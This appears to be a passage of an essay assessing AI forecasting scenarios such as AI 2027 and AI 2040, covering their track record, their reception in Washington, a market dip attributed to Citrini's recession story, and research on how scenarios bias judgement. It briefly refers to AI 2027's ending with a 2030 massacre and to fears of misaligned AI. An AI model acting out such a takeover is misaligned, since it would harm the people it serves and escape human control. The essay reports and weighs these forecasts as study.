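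The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even *AI 2027* had the leading company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

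Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, but he cites its authors' own figure of 70–90%, so this isn't an independent grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions from a similar work, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. Three were on track, four were open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong.

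All these grades concern the run-up to AGI. The post-AGI endings can't be checked yet, because the massacre in *AI 2027* is set in 2030 and the worlds from the 2022 contest are set in 2045. Todd notes that large effects on GDP and employment haven't appeared yet, as most forecasters expected, so even the early social changes in these worlds remain mostly untested.

If a scenario's early events match reality, that is only weak evidence that its later events will too. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build ever better AIs at an accelerating rate. They think early events like those we have seen had a 60% chance of happening if an explosion is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. Seeing those events should raise their estimate from 20% to about 27%. It would not help them judge which of the scenario's two endings is more likely, since both endings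 share the same story until the committee votes in October 2027.

When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make people trust him, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". His 2021 essay covered a few technical transitions, from text predictors to chatbots to agents. The later scenario has more, including an intelligence explosion.

### What did readers in Washington do?

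According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for The New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month, Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest and was worried. The Irish Examiner says more cautiously that Vance "appeared to reference" *AI 2027* while discussing the AI race with China.

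A decision that the scenario changed is harder to find. One forum reader concluded from Vance's interview that the scenario had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously, while another thought it remarkable that a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable at all. Over a year later, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his wary tone about some uses of AI with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. But he was complaining about people treating AI as a person, so his wariness there can't be credited to the scenario.

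The AI Futures Project's list of posts includes testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The testimony shows that senators were willing to listen, but a bill or an order that drew on the scenario would be better evidence of influence.

### Did a story move the stock market?

The clearest claim that an AI scenario had an immediate effect is about "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a blog post depicting a recession. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published it on Sunday 22 February 2026. The post is written as a market report from June 2028, after AI agents have replaced much of the white-collar workforce and consumer spending has collapsed. Citrini describes it as a "scenario, not a prediction".

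On Monday the Dow Jones fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell about 1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reports that many companies named in the Citrini post fell much further. The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

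Citrini's scenario only partly explains the market's fall on 23 February. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) attributes IBM's fall to new features in Anthropic's coding tool, and says IBM pulled the Dow down. Investors were also trying to work out what changes to American tariffs would mean. The market had fallen further on 12 February, without any influence from Citrini. Fortune (2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost 1.6% that day as investors sold companies that AI might harm, and that the advertising technology firm AppLovin lost 19.7%.

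The falls in the shares of named companies are better evidence of the post's effect than the falls in the indexes, but the post named the kinds of company that investors were already worried about. Comparing these companies with similar ones that the post left out would show more. The post most likely gave nervous investors a reason to sell particular shares, and the market might well have fallen anyway.

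Within days, the essay also drew a rebuttal from Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, which accused it of ignoring basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Even if the rebuttal is right, a story specific enough for economists to criticize can be useful.

### Do scenarios improve judgement?

A scenario could be inaccurate and still help people think, and psychologists have tested this on subjects other than AI. People are usually too sure of their estimates. When asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, they tend to give one that is far too narrow. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that working through scenarios led people to widen their ranges. He argued that a detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely than it should, which offsets people's bias toward ignoring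 such outcomes.

Working through scenarios can also distort people's judgment of how likely they are. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered several possible futures for a country in detail. Each future came to seem more likely, and the experts gave probabilities that added up to more than one. The flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were the most susceptible.

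Suppose an expert gives four mutually exclusive futures probabilities of 50%, 40%, 30% and 30%. These add up to 150%, so at least one must be too high. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 33%, 27%, 20% and 20%, which add up to 100%, but this assumes that every estimate was inflated in the same proportion. If the expert spent most of the exercise on the first future, that estimate probably needs the largest cut.

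Readers who assign probabilities to several competing scenarios can tell they have overestimated if the total exceeds one, but readers of a single scenario have no such check. Before the American election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated the outcome it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Readers who know only *AI 2027* are in a similar position, since they have been shown only one outcome.

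Writers may benefit from these exercises more than readers do. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing a possibility out sometimes shows him that it is less plausible than he had thought, because he can't fix the holes in the plot. It also raises new questions, such as what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings, which he hadn't considered before writing the 2021 essay. He then uses the finished story to adjust his forecasts when events move faster or slower than it described. This is useful, but an author who has spent months on a story may also be slow to notice that events no longer resemble it.

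### Fiction, marketing and the race

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He accepts that something like it is conceivable but thinks events are far more likely to go differently, and he finds the argument for its central prediction weak. He also considers such stories practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is near. He says that podcasts promoted the scenario without airing his rebuttal, and that Washington adopted its talking points and built national policy around a fantasy.

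Marcus wrote this after the authors had moved their dates later, and he took the change as a concession that AGI wouldn't arrive this decade. The November update has since reversed that change. Marcus's own record is also mixed. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a forecast in July 2025 about the progress in mathematics that AI has now made, and Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

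His claim about policy is also too strong. The United States was restricting chip sales to China in 2022, more than two years before *AI 2027* came out, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years. Washington and investors therefore knew about the race before Kokotajlo described it. But Marcus's complaint about the missing rebuttals is a good one, and Carroll's experiment supports it. If officials heard one vivid scenario and no rival to it, they probably became too confident in it, whoever turns out to be right about AGI.

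Other critics worry that stories about a race encourage people to race. Readers who fear misaligned AI will want both the American and the Chinese company in the scenario to slow down, while those who fear China will want America to hurry. RAND's players split similarly after reading identical briefings, so an author can't control which lesson readers take.

Lifland and colleagues reply that they were trying to predict events, not recommend them, and that stories complement ordinary forecasts without replacing them. *AI 2040* is a better answer because it sets out what they do recommend. They now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is hard to mistake for advice to go faster. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends *AI 2040* with Milton Friedman's idea that political change happens in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready.

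*AI 2027* may still have encouraged a race, since good intentions don't determine how officials read it. It did anticipate the danger of having only one story in circulation. It invited readers to argue against it and announced plans to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.
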